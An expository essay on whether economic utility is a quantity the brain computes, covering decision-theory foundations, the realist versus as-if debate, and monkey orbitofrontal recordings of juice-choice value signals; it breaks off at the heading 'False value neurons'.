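# Brain Value Signals and Whether Utility Is Real

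## Utility, two readings of it, and how brain activity is measured

Utility is a number that economists and decision theorists give to each thing a person or animal could choose, so that preferred options get higher numbers. The idea goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people judge a gamble by the satisfaction its prizes would bring, and that an extra coin brings less satisfaction to the rich than to the poor. Utilitarian philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today use it to describe preferences instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that giving A a higher utility than B usually just records that the agent prefers A.

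Since the late 1990s, neuroscientists have found cells and regions in the front of the brain whose activity varies with how much an animal or person values an option. Some neuroscientists, most prominently Paul Glimcher, conclude that utility is a quantity the brain computes. Critics answer that the activity merely correlates with a number the experimenters calculated from the subject's choices. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how experimenters calculate that number and partly on what electrodes and brain scanners can detect.

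### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who can go to Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff, and who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Any three increasing numbers, such as 1, 2 and 3 or 0, 5 and 1,000, can represent this order when assigned to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff respectively. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist whenever the traveller's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the traveller can compare any two options, and transitive if a traveller who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, also likes C at least as much as A.

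Order alone stops being enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The expected utility of each act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here are two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes identically:

| | Wet | Dry, with umbrella | Dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
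|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Second set | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

The walker should take the umbrella under the first set of numbers but leave it at home under the second, so the distances between the numbers have to mean something too.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure those distances by offering gambles. The experimenter offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, then adjusts the odds until the traveller has no preference. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

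This procedure assumes that the traveller ranks gambles by their expected utility. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. They kept completeness and transitivity and added two axioms. Continuity requires that for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that a lottery never becomes worse when one prize is replaced with another that the agent likes at least as much and the rest stay the same.

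The proof runs roughly as follows. Continuity implies that the agent likes each prize exactly as much as some gamble between the best and worst prizes. The chance of the best prize in that gamble serves as the prize's utility. Independence implies that replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change how much the agent likes the lottery. These replacements reduce the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst prizes, in which the chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. An agent who prefers a higher chance of the best prize therefore ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

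The theorem also implies that an agent who breaks an axiom has no such function. Many people break the independence axiom. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. In each choice, the two options share a 66% chance of the same outcome. Removing it leaves the same trade both times, so no assignment of utilities fits both answers. This is called the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais.

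Where a utility function exists, it is never the only one. The traveller's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 could as well be 1, 4 and 5. Multiplying the first set by 4 and adding 1 gives the second. This is a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Because the chances in any gamble add up to one, the transformation turns every expected utility *E* into 4*E* + 1 and leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. Other transformations do not preserve that ranking. Squaring the first set gives 0, 9/16 and 1, which keeps the cities in order but gives the 3/4 chance of Cardiff a higher expected utility than Bangkok, even though the traveller is indifferent between them.

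Every permitted change of scale preserves the relative size of the gaps. On both scales, the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to ask whether Cardiff is worth five times as much as Amsterdam, or whether Cardiff is worth more to one traveller than to another.

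### Two readings

Bernoulli's formula is nearly the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but Moscati (2023) points out in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* that utility plays a different role in each theory. If Bernoulli's theory is read as an account of mental processes, the chooser works out the utility of each prize, multiplies it by the prize's chance, adds up the products for each gamble and takes the gamble with the highest total, so utility drives the choice. In the later theory, the chooser ranks the gambles and takes the top one. The theorist derives the utility function from that ranking, and the function plays no part in the decision. The two functions can also differ in shape, with one flattening as the prizes grow while the other steepens.

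On the realist reading, which follows Bernoulli, utility is a state or quantity in the agent that exists independently of the modelling and helps explain the agent's choices. On the constructivist reading, utility is only a representation of the agent's preferences that the theorist builds from choices. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (2026), describes the disagreement as one about the direction of explanation. Realists explain preferences by what underlies them, whereas constructivists explain the form of the function by the preferences, together with some conventions about scales. Elliott is mainly concerned with degrees of belief, but the same distinction can be made for utility.

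A realist is committed to the relative spacing of the traveller's utilities, but does not have to believe that the traveller's head contains the number 3/4. Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that features that change under an affine transformation, such as the zero point, do not count as real facts about an agent's utilities. Buchak also separates whether preferences define utility from whether utility is psychologically real, which leaves room for positions between the two readings.

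For a constructivist, talk of an agent "seeking utility" is confused. *Utility function*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, gives the example of an agent that chooses chocolate ice cream. The utility number just measures how strongly the agent favors chocolate compared with everything else, and the agent is not using the chocolate to get a further thing called utility.

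Many economists decline to take sides and treat expected utility as an as-if model, which they use to predict behaviour without claiming that people carry out the calculation it describes. The standard example is Milton Friedman's expert billiards player. We can predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the relevant geometry, judges every angle exactly by eye and instantly solves the equations, though nobody thinks the player does this. The prediction works because someone who couldn't somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. Friedman and Leonard Savage had already defended expected utility this way in 1948. In a passage that Moscati quotes, they wrote that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and added that the theory's validity did not depend on whether psychologists could find evidence of the calculation.

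Still, something in the billiards player produces the shots. The realist wants to know what it is, which even a good as-if model does not specify.

### Why choices cannot settle the matter

Suppose one traveller chooses between gambles by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results, while another ranks them in some other way that happens to obey the axioms. They will book the same tickets. Observing more of their choices would not reveal which method each uses, since by hypothesis they agree on every choice.

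Even when the method of calculation is settled, the same choices can fit different utilities. Compared with the walker in the first umbrella example, a second walker might give rain a probability of only 0.3, but value every outcome twice as much if it rains and four sevenths as much if it stays dry. For this walker, taking the umbrella comes to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20/7, which is 5, and leaving it comes to 0.7 × 40/7, which is 4. These are the first walker's totals, and the two will agree about any other act whose outcome depends on the rain. Elliott explains that, in general, lowering the belief in a state of the world and raising the utilities in that state to match changes no preferences. An experimenter can rule out such alternatives by announcing the odds and making sure the subject believes them, but this doesn't settle how the subject gets from odds and prizes to a choice.

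Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, used cases like these to argue that an agent who can be represented as having certain degrees of belief need not really have them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, went further and argued that representation theorems can characterise neither degrees of belief nor utilities. Realists usually reply that if someone's preferences look just as they would if beliefs and desires had produced them by the expected-utility rule, then they were probably produced that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions this inference to the best explanation with some sympathy.

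The reply is reasonable, but it works only if the rival explanations are worse, and those were built to fit the same choices. Clithero, Tankersley and Huettel (2008), in *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, give an ordinary example of two shoppers who buy the same sale item, one because the bargain is tempting and the other to avoid regretting it later. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond their choices.

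For a long time, nobody could measure feelings directly. In 1871 the economist William Jevons doubted that anyone ever would, and thought feelings would have to be estimated from their effects. According to Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec in *Neuroeconomics* (2005), economists had largely dropped feelings by the 1940s and worked with choices alone, because feelings were supposed to predict behaviour but behaviour was the only evidence for them. Camerer and his colleagues think this made sense while nobody could observe the brain's workings, but stopped making sense once instruments made that possible.

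The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer disagreed. In an essay that the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes at length, they insisted that no physiological examination could identify a person's aversion to risk, which "can only be revealed through choice behavior". In their view, a theory inspired by the brain is useful to economists only if it predicts new choices, in which case they can test it on choices. Clithero and colleagues accept that choices could in principle test any economic model, but reply that nobody can collect all the choices this would take, so knowledge of mechanisms helps in deciding which experiments to run. Gul and Pesendorfer's position seems defensible for an economist who only wants to predict behaviour, but it doesn't address the realist's question of what produces the choices.

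Neuroeconomists, who study choice with the tools of economics and neuroscience, have instead generally assumed by default that the as-if theories describe something in the brain, and have looked for it there (Hayden and Niv, *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*).

### Two regions and two instruments

The search has centred on two neighbouring parts of the frontal lobe. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies just above the eyes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the lobe, nearer the line where the brain's two halves meet. In many studies the two labels partly overlap.

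Single-neuron recording measures brain activity at the finest scale. Researchers insert a very thin electrode into the brain and count the electrical pulses that one cell fires, typically while a monkey chooses between drinks. They can then test, for example, whether the cell fires faster when more juice is offered. Because the electrode damages tissue, researchers use this method almost entirely on animals.

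In people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. Active neurons draw in more blood, and the oxygen in it alters its magnetic properties, which the scanner picks up. Researchers usually compare scans from two tasks, or look for places where the signal rises and falls with some quantity, such as the price a person would pay for a snack. Camerer and colleagues cite simultaneous recordings of neurons and the fMRI signal, which confirm that the signal reflects the input to neurons and their processing of it. But the signal is coarse and arrives seconds late. By their figures, a typical scanner in 2005 resolved about 3 millimetres, while neural processes were thought to run on a scale of 0.1 millimetres, a 27,000-fold difference in volume. The scanner also took several seconds to resolve processes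 thought to last about a tenth of a second.

When the fMRI signal in part of the brain grows with value, the scan does not show whether one population of cells there tracks value or several populations track different things that add up to something resembling value. An electrode can separate these cells, but it samples only a few at a time.

Most of the single-cell evidence therefore comes from monkey OFC, while the human scans point mainly to vmPFC. Many studies treat these as one area. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, warns against this because OFC and vmPFC belong to different brain networks and communicate little with each other. Petracca adds that vmPFC has few connections to the areas that control movement, so it probably lacks the signals needed to work out the cost of an action. Monkey and human anatomy match only roughly, and Petracca thinks further comparative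 work is needed to show that human vmPFC is the counterpart of monkey OFC. Value signals from monkey cells and human scans thus differ in species, instrument and quite possibly brain area, so agreement between them is weaker support for a single brain quantity than if only one of these differed.

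## The argument that the brain computes utility

### From "as if" to "because"

Friedman's model of the billiards player predicts the shots without describing how the player makes them. The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher wants a theory that both predicts people's choices and describes how they make them. In *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making*, Wu and Glimcher (2018) start from the economist Paul Samuelson's result, from the 1930s, that people whose choices are consistent behave as if they had an internal measure of each option's worth and always chose the highest-scoring option. Many neuroeconomists now think these people behave this way because they do have such a measure, in the firing rates of their neurons, and their brains pick the option with the highest rate.

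An "as if" theory and a "because" theory can predict all the same choices but be falsified by different evidence. If the billiards player's brain does no trigonometry, Friedman's model is unaffected, but a theory that the player really solves the equations is false. Glimcher accepted the risk of being proved wrong in this way in *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2011), which a chapter-by-chapter review on LessWrong describes as offering a "hard theory of 'because'". The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, a critic, calls the quantity in this theory "true" utility. Glimcher, Dorris and Bayer had already explained the motive for such a theory in *Physiological utility theory and the neuroeconomics of choice* (2005). After Allais and others found choices that the standard theory could not accommodate, economists either narrowed what the theory had to cover or described how people depart from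 it. Glimcher and his colleagues thought both approaches fruitful, but neither aimed at a complete account of human decision making, and they hoped physiology would help to supply one.

The book's model for such a theory comes from vision. Brightness is a subjective experience, yet people's sensitivity to each wavelength of light matches how strongly rhodopsin, a pigment in the retina, absorbs it. The match is convincing partly because chemists can measure rhodopsin's absorption in a test tube, without asking anyone how bright a light looks. It is much less clear that anyone can measure value in the brain without first observing an animal's choices.

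### How the mechanism would work

Glimcher's own evidence came from eye movements. Platt and Glimcher (1999) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain that helps direct gaze, while monkeys earned juice by looking at one target or another. The activity varied with the size and probability of the reward, which together determine its expected value. In *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability of Action* (Dorris and Glimcher, 2004), monkeys played a strategic game. In equilibrium, a player who keeps mixing two moves must expect the same value from both, since otherwise the player would do better by making only one of them. The neurons fired at roughly equal rates for the two moves, as expected if firing tracks a move's value.

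Such results led to a two-stage model. A valuation network, which includes OFC, vmPFC and a deeper structure, the striatum, learns and stores what things are worth. A choice network then compares the options. The comparison is easiest to picture in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that contains a map of possible eye movements. Each candidate movement produces activity at its own location on the map. At some point the strongest activity rises abruptly and suppresses the rest, and the eyes move to the matching spot.

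The stored values have to come from somewhere, and Wu and Glimcher trace them partly to learning. In the model they favour, the learner keeps an estimate *V* of the reward still to come. At each moment the learner calculates an error,

*δ* = *r* + *γV′* − *V*,

where *r* is the reward just received, *V′* is the estimate for the next moment, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The learner then adds a fraction *α* of the error to *V*. Suppose a monkey repeatedly gets a drop of juice worth 10 units with nothing to follow, *V* starts at 0, and *α* is one half. *V* rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, while the error shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

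In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that certain dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain behave like this error. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired in a burst at the cue instead, and they fired less than usual if the juice failed to arrive. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean later worked out axioms that any such error signal must satisfy, and Caplin and colleagues found that activity in the lower part of the striatum satisfied them. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the activity could have violated the axioms no matter what values the experimenters assigned to the rewards. But it is evidence about learning, and a brain can track the reward it expects without making choices by comparing such expectations.

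Supporters of the theory disagree about what the brain attaches value to. When someone chooses between a peach and a mango, the brain might value the fruits or the acts of reaching for them. Neurons in LIP seemed to support the action view, since each responds only to a particular part of the scene. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa argues that the brain values goods. He and John Assad found cells in monkey OFC that track the value of a juice wherever it appears. Petracca reports that Glimcher has broadly accepted the goods view but suspects that some decisions shift from goods to actions along the way. A realist could accept either answer, though on the action view the utility of a mango would depend on how hard it is to reach.

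### How firing rates differ from utilities

Glimcher calls the firing rate "subjective value". Padoa-Schioppa uses the term for how much an option is worth to the chooser, which is clearer because it leaves open whether neurons encode that worth. Under either definition, a firing rate cannot be utility as economists define it, and Wu and Glimcher say so.

The traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 3/4 and 1, but 1, 4 and 5 would have served equally well. Neurons' firing rates, however, have a fixed scale, from zero to about a thousand times a second, the fastest that neurons can physically fire. Neuroeconomists therefore look for rates that have a straight-line relation to expected utility. Average rates of 10 times a second for Amsterdam, 40 for Bangkok and 50 for Cardiff would qualify, because the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok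 to Cardiff, as it is in the traveller's utilities. Rates of 10, 30 and 50 would put the cities in the right order but would not qualify, because the two steps would be equal.

Firing rates are also noisy. Suppose the rates for Bangkok and Cardiff vary independently around their averages, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7. Bangkok's rate will then be higher than Cardiff's about 16% of the time, and the traveller will book Bangkok. Amsterdam's rate will almost never be higher than Cardiff's. Standard utility theory does not allow such reversals, so the closest economic equivalent is a random utility model, in which an option's utility varies from one choice to the next. Camerer (2013), in *A Review Essay about Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis by Paul Glimcher*, considers the neural evidence for a simple model of this kind quite strong, provided one allows for the effect of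 the other available options.

Finally, a utility function on the constructivist reading summarises choices, whereas Glimcher's firing rates produce them. Wu and Glimcher infer that the rates should agree with choice, apart from noise, even when the choices break the axioms. People with Allais's preferences have no expected-utility function, but on this view firing rates still produce their choices. A brain could therefore use values to choose without computing utility. However, if researchers refuse to call a signal subjective value unless it agrees with choice, their definition guarantees the agreement, and finding it confirms nothing.

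### The argument in premises

Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary on *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, puts the core of the argument in a few lines. Neurons in OFC and vmPFC encode the subjective value of the goods on offer and of the chosen good, and damage to these areas disrupts economic decisions. Together, Padoa-Schioppa thinks, these facts strongly suggest that choices rest on the value signals, which would be a breakthrough compared with theories in which value is only an "as if" concept. Glimcher's version begins further back, with consistent choice. If we combine the two and add the steps they leave implicit, we get:

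1. People and animals choose consistently enough, at least in simple settings, for a utility function to describe their choices.
2. The simplest mechanism that would produce such choices gives each option a value on a single scale and selects the option with the highest value.
3. Activity in certain parts of the brain varies with the value of the options.
4. This activity places unlike goods on one scale.
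5. Distances on that scale match the distances between utilities.
6. The activity causes the choices.

Therefore the brain computes utility, give or take an arbitrary zero and unit, and people choose as they do because of it.

The Allais paradox already limits premise 1. Premise 2 turns a fact about behaviour into a hypothesis about the brain, and there is a decent case for it. Ten foods make 45 pairs. Suppose a brain stored an unrelated answer for every pair. Only about one in ten million of the possible sets of answers is free of circles, in which the animal prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The brain would also need ten new answers for an eleventh food, whereas a brain that stored one value per food would need one new number, and its preferences could never form a circle.

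Padoa-Schioppa also argues from choices between goods that differ in kind. Someone choosing between two lottery tickets can compare their prizes and their chances of winning. Apple and orange juice can't be compared this way, because apple flavour is neither larger nor smaller than orange flavour. Padoa-Schioppa concludes that the only way to compare them is to compute the subjective value of each.

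That seems too strong, because a monkey could learn to take the orange juice whenever there is at least twice as much of it, without valuing either juice separately. Likewise, a brain could keep the ten foods in a ranked list, which would also prevent circular preferences but wouldn't record how much better one food is than another. Consistent choices make it reasonable to guess that the brain uses a single scale. They give much less reason to expect the distances on that scale to match those of a utility function, which depend on how the animal ranks gambles.

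### The objection that economics makes no claims about brains

Gul and Pesendorfer would deny that economics supports the step from premise 1 to premise 2. In their slides on *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, they argue that neuroscientific evidence cannot refute economic models because the models contain no assumptions about the physiology of the brain. Their example is risk aversion. Camerer and colleagues had traced much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear largely to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. The finance theorist Jonathan Ingersoll had defined risk-averse people as those with a concave utility function, one that flattens as wealth grows. Gul and Pesendorfer say that which statement is more true depends on the discipline, since researchers in each use the term to ask different questions.

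In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) identify three claims in this position and reject them all. The first is that only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory. They reply that new instruments keep changing what a science can observe, so no discipline can fix its evidence in advance. The second is that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. They reply that theories are often about more than the evidence for them, as when archaeologists use the pots they dig up to support theories about how people lived. The third is that an economic theory should only represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. They call this insistence on maximisation a dogma.

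Dietrich and List, however, only partly support Glimcher. They hold that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind, but they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to reduce decision theory to neuroscience. On their view, one can be a realist about utility without expecting to find it in particular cells.

In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replies on economists' own terms. Several theories often explain the same choices, and he expects brain evidence to rule some of them out. For example, about a dozen theories explain the Ellsberg paradox, in which most people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Gul and Pesendorfer had also complained that Camerer and colleagues had no example of observing a parameter of choice, such as a person's degree of risk aversion, through brain imaging. Camerer cites a study by Hsu and colleagues (2005),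 who estimated from choices how strongly each person disliked unknown odds. People who disliked them less had less activity in the right OFC. The researchers extended this relationship to zero activity and predicted that the measure of dislike would be 0.85 in patients with damage to the area. The patients' choices gave 0.82.

Gul and Pesendorfer demand that a theory inspired by the brain predict the choices of new people. The researchers did this, which answers the charge of irrelevance, at least in one case. Their result tells us less about utility, because they had estimated the parameter from choices, and OFC could affect how people treat unknown odds without holding a value for each option.

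Others defend a role for neuroscience on more general grounds. Harrison and Ross, who side with Glimcher's branch of the field, object in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily treat some processing variables, but not others, as unimportant to economics. Econlib (2006) takes the middle position that neuroscience cannot contradict basic economics but can fill in details that economic theory leaves open, such as whether people value money directly. Padoa-Schioppa's *The syllogism of neuro-economics* (2008) argues that neuroscience can in principle contribute to economics indirectly, because neural data can improve psychological theories and psychological insights can improve economic models. Padoa-Schioppa left open whether it would do so. Because the syllogism concerns the usefulness of neuroscience to economists, it could be sound even if the brain computed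 nothing like utility.

Gul and Pesendorfer are right that Samuelson's result contains no claim about brains, so Glimcher has to add one. Nothing prevents him from doing so. Camerer remarks that one can search for firing rates that correlate with utilities inferred from choices, even though economists did not develop utility theory for that purpose. But economists' success in predicting what people buy does not support the added claim, because an as-if model would predict those purchases equally well.

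### Five tests for a value signal

Support for Glimcher's claim therefore has to come from the signals themselves. To show that activity varies with value (premise 3), researchers must first identify a signal independently of the choices it is supposed to explain. They usually calculate subjective value from an animal's choices and then look for neurons whose activity follows the result, but this search might well turn up a neuron that merely registered the coming choice. Economists have faced a similar problem. Camerer and colleagues (2004) explain in *How can neuroscience inform economics?* that the theory of revealed preference equates preferences with choices, and escapes circularity only by requiring consistency, so that later choices can prove it wrong. Neuroscientists can apply the same kind of test by identifying a signal in one set of choices and using it to predict others.

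The signal must also cover different kinds of goods (premise 4). A neuron that fires faster for more apple juice might be tracking volume or sweetness rather than value. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of apple juice and two drops of orange juice, a signal on a common scale should be equally strong for both. The same should hold when the experimenter offers food instead of juice.

To match utility, the signal needs the right spacing as well as the right order (premise 5). A response that flattens as rewards grow, like Bernoulli's diminishing satisfaction, is weak evidence by itself because, as Wu and Glimcher note, the senses already compress quantities such as sugar concentration in a similar way. Gambles provide a stricter test, since the signal for a gamble should fall at the point predicted by the expected-utility formula. Researchers can also test neurons against the axioms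 one at a time, as in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*.

The signal must also cause choice (premise 6). It could track value without affecting choice, as a speedometer needle tracks a car's speed without moving the car. The best evidence would come from changing the signal. If researchers artificially raise the activity that stands for apple juice, the monkey should choose apple juice more often, much as it would if they had offered a larger drop. Damage to a whole region is harder to interpret because it may also disturb memory or attention.

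A signal could meet all these demands and still leave premise 2 in doubt, so the value account also has to explain choice better than rival accounts that do without values. Suppose an animal has learned through reward to reach for some things more readily than others. This tendency would be stronger for better options and would cause the animal's choices, so on many trials it would look just like a value. To distinguish them, researchers need situations in which the two would lead to different choices, such as when a food the animal has always taken suddenly loses its appeal. An animal that computes values from what it now wants can switch at once, while one that relies on a learned tendency may keep reaching for the food until experience weakens the habit.

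## How single neurons that track value are identified

### Measuring value with juice

Most later searches for value neurons build on an experiment that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad published in 2006. They recorded from single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) while monkeys chose between two juices. The monkey looked at a point at the center of a screen, the two offers appeared to the left and right, and the monkey chose one by moving its eyes to it. The amounts offered varied from trial to trial.

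Varying the amounts matters because a monkey that prefers grape juice to apple juice will still take the apple juice if there is enough of it. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that chooses one unit of grape juice over three units of apple juice only half the time. Suppose this monkey nearly always chooses one unit of grape over one unit of apple, but nearly always chooses six units of apple over one unit of grape. Plotting the share of apple choices against the amount of apple juice then gives an S-shaped curve. The curve crosses 50% at three units of apple, so one unit of grape is worth three of apple to this monkey.

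The experimenters can now put every offer on one scale, with a drop of apple juice as the unit. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) points out that this assumes value grows in proportion to quantity. If the monkey cared less and less about each extra drop of apple, one drop of grape could be worth the same as three drops of apple even though two drops of grape were not worth the same as six of apple.

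Here are four possible trials for this monkey, with all values in drops of apple juice:

| Offer | Monkey takes | Value of grape offer | Value of apple offer | Chosen value | Total value | Drops received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 1 apple | grape | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | apple | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 grape or 1 apple | grape | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 grape or 3 apple | grape | 9 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

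A neuron's firing might follow any of these columns. To find out which, researchers use regression, fitting a straight line between each candidate and the cell's firing rate to see which line fits best. Suppose a cell fires 11, 17, 17 and 23 times a second on the four trials, which is always 5 plus twice the chosen value. Like the real cells described in the Harvard Gazette, it fires equally for six drops of apple and two drops of grape, so it isn't tracking volume. The number of drops received explains only 14% of the variation in its firing. Total value, however, explains 94%, because a pair of offers worth more in total usually contains a better option. Real cells are noisy, so researchers need many trials and a wide range of offers to separate candidates this similar.

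Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested numerous candidates, including total value and the difference between the two values. Three variables explained the population's activity significantly better than the rest, and they correspond to three kinds of cell:

- An offer value cell follows the value of one of the juices on offer. A cell for grape would fire at the same rate on the first two trials in the table, although the monkey took grape on one and apple on the other.
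- A chosen value cell follows the value of whatever the monkey takes, like the cell in the example.
- A chosen juice cell fires at one rate when the monkey takes grape and at another when it takes apple, whatever the amounts.

The claim that the brain chooses by comparing values depends most on offer value cells. A chosen value exists only after the monkey has chosen, so a chosen value cell might only record the result. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* therefore treats offer value as the input to the decision and the other two variables as its output.

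### Goods or actions

If an LIP cell like those Platt and Glimcher recorded in 1999 responds to targets on the left of the screen, swapping the positions of the two juices should change its firing, because looking left now gets the monkey a different juice. The OFC cells' firing did not change with such swaps, and the chosen value cells' firing did not depend on which way the monkey had to move its eyes.

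Padoa-Schioppa takes this independence to mean that the monkey compares the juices themselves and works out the eye movement afterwards. The result has held up fairly well in monkeys. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2014) found no spatial tuning there, and it came from Glimcher's laboratory, which had started out with the action view. In rodents, however, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that OFC cells are spatially selective, perhaps because the area is only roughly equivalent to monkey OFC.

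Some studies did find OFC cells in monkeys whose firing varied with location. In one, by Tsujimoto and colleagues, a monkey had to remember which of two targets it had looked at last, then follow an instruction either to stay with that target or to shift to the other. Some cells fired differently depending on which target the monkey selected. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the two targets differed only in location, so a cell that encoded "this target rather than that one", much as a chosen juice cell encodes "grape rather than apple", would have seemed to encode a place.

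That is a fair reading of Tsujimoto's experiment, but if experimenters can always redescribe a location as the identity of a good, no recording could count against the goods view. They need tasks in which goods and locations vary independently. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) used such a task in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*. A symbol showed whether an offer would require a large or a small eye movement, so a cell could track the value of a particular juice, of whatever was on the left, or of whichever option required the smaller movement. The researchers recorded from 786 cells, and the responses typically did not depend on location. To their surprise, though, some cells followed the value of the option that required the larger movement, or of the one that required the smaller. These cells don't track a type of juice, but they don't fit the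 action view either, since the option with the smaller movement could be on either side.

The goods view is weakest at explaining how the brain includes the cost of an action. Petracca describes recordings in which the anterior cingulate cortex, which neighbours OFC, combined payoff, probability and effort when costs varied, while OFC mainly encoded payoff. It is unclear whether the anterior cingulate passes costs to OFC, where the brain then compares goods, or OFC passes values to the anterior cingulate. Petracca also doubts that choices from a fixed menu are typical. Someone choosing between two wines may pick up the bottles, hold them to the light and read the labels, and these actions can change how the brain makes the choice.

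Padoa-Schioppa has set out three conditions for showing that the brain compares actions. The neural activity must be part of the control of movement, it must vary with subjective value, and it must not just result from a decision already made elsewhere. The LIP signal clearly varies with reward. Showing that it precedes the decision is much harder, because an animal that had already chosen the better juice would also prepare more strongly to look at it.

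### When the measure of value comes from choice

Every value in the table comes from the monkey's own choices. Hayden and Niv argue that this creates a problem that better recordings cannot solve. Suppose researchers find neurons whose firing matches the measured value perfectly and changes whenever that value is changed. The neurons might encode what the juice is worth to the monkey, or they might encode its inclination to pick the juice, which can also depend on where it is looking or on a habit of repeating its last movement. To tell which, researchers would need a case where worth and inclination differ, but they can measure worth only through what the monkey picks. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem" because, as in Einstein's physics, there is no outside frame of reference for calibrating the measurement.

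Some experiments seem to change people's preferences without changing what the options are worth. Tom Schonberg and colleagues got people to choose certain options more often by directing more attention to them. Other researchers shifted preferences by first inducing people to choose an item. If a value signal tracks what an item is worth, it should not change in these experiments, but Hayden and Niv report that activity in OFC and other areas associated with value does change.

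They take this as evidence against a pure value signal. A realist can answer that the training made people want the items more, so a value signal should have changed. The experiments can't show which description is correct, as Hayden and Niv would predict.

How much the difficulty of separating worth from inclination matters depends on what the realist means by subjective value. If it is whatever state makes an animal favour one option over another, the two don't need to be separated. Recordings can still count against this version of realism, for example by showing that the state doesn't place different goods on one scale. The difficulty is much more serious for someone who thinks the signal shows how good the juice is for the monkey, over and above the monkey's tendency to take it.

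Even the first kind of realist has to exclude signals that vary with value only because they track something value affects. A monkey, for example, pays more attention to a large reward, gets more excited by it and moves towards it more vigorously. A neuron might also respond to a particular picture or flavour and match the order of the values by chance. Suppose a cell responds at three arbitrary rates to three juices. The rates can fall in six possible orders. One matches the monkey's ranking and another reverses it, so a third of such cells will seem to rise or fall with value. Hayden and Niv think such coincidences may explain some reported value cells, since many experiments use only a few options, and OFC contains cells that fall with value as well as cells that rise. A chance match is less likely in the juice experiment, because it has to hold over many different amounts.

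Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which a monkey sees two cues together in a combination it has never seen before, each promising 0.1 millilitres of juice. A value neuron should respond to the pair as it does to a single cue that promises 0.2 millilitres. There would be no reason to expect this of a neuron that responds to particular cues or rewards. The test does not assume that twice the juice is worth twice as much, since both offers promise the same total amount. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run it.

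### False value neurons

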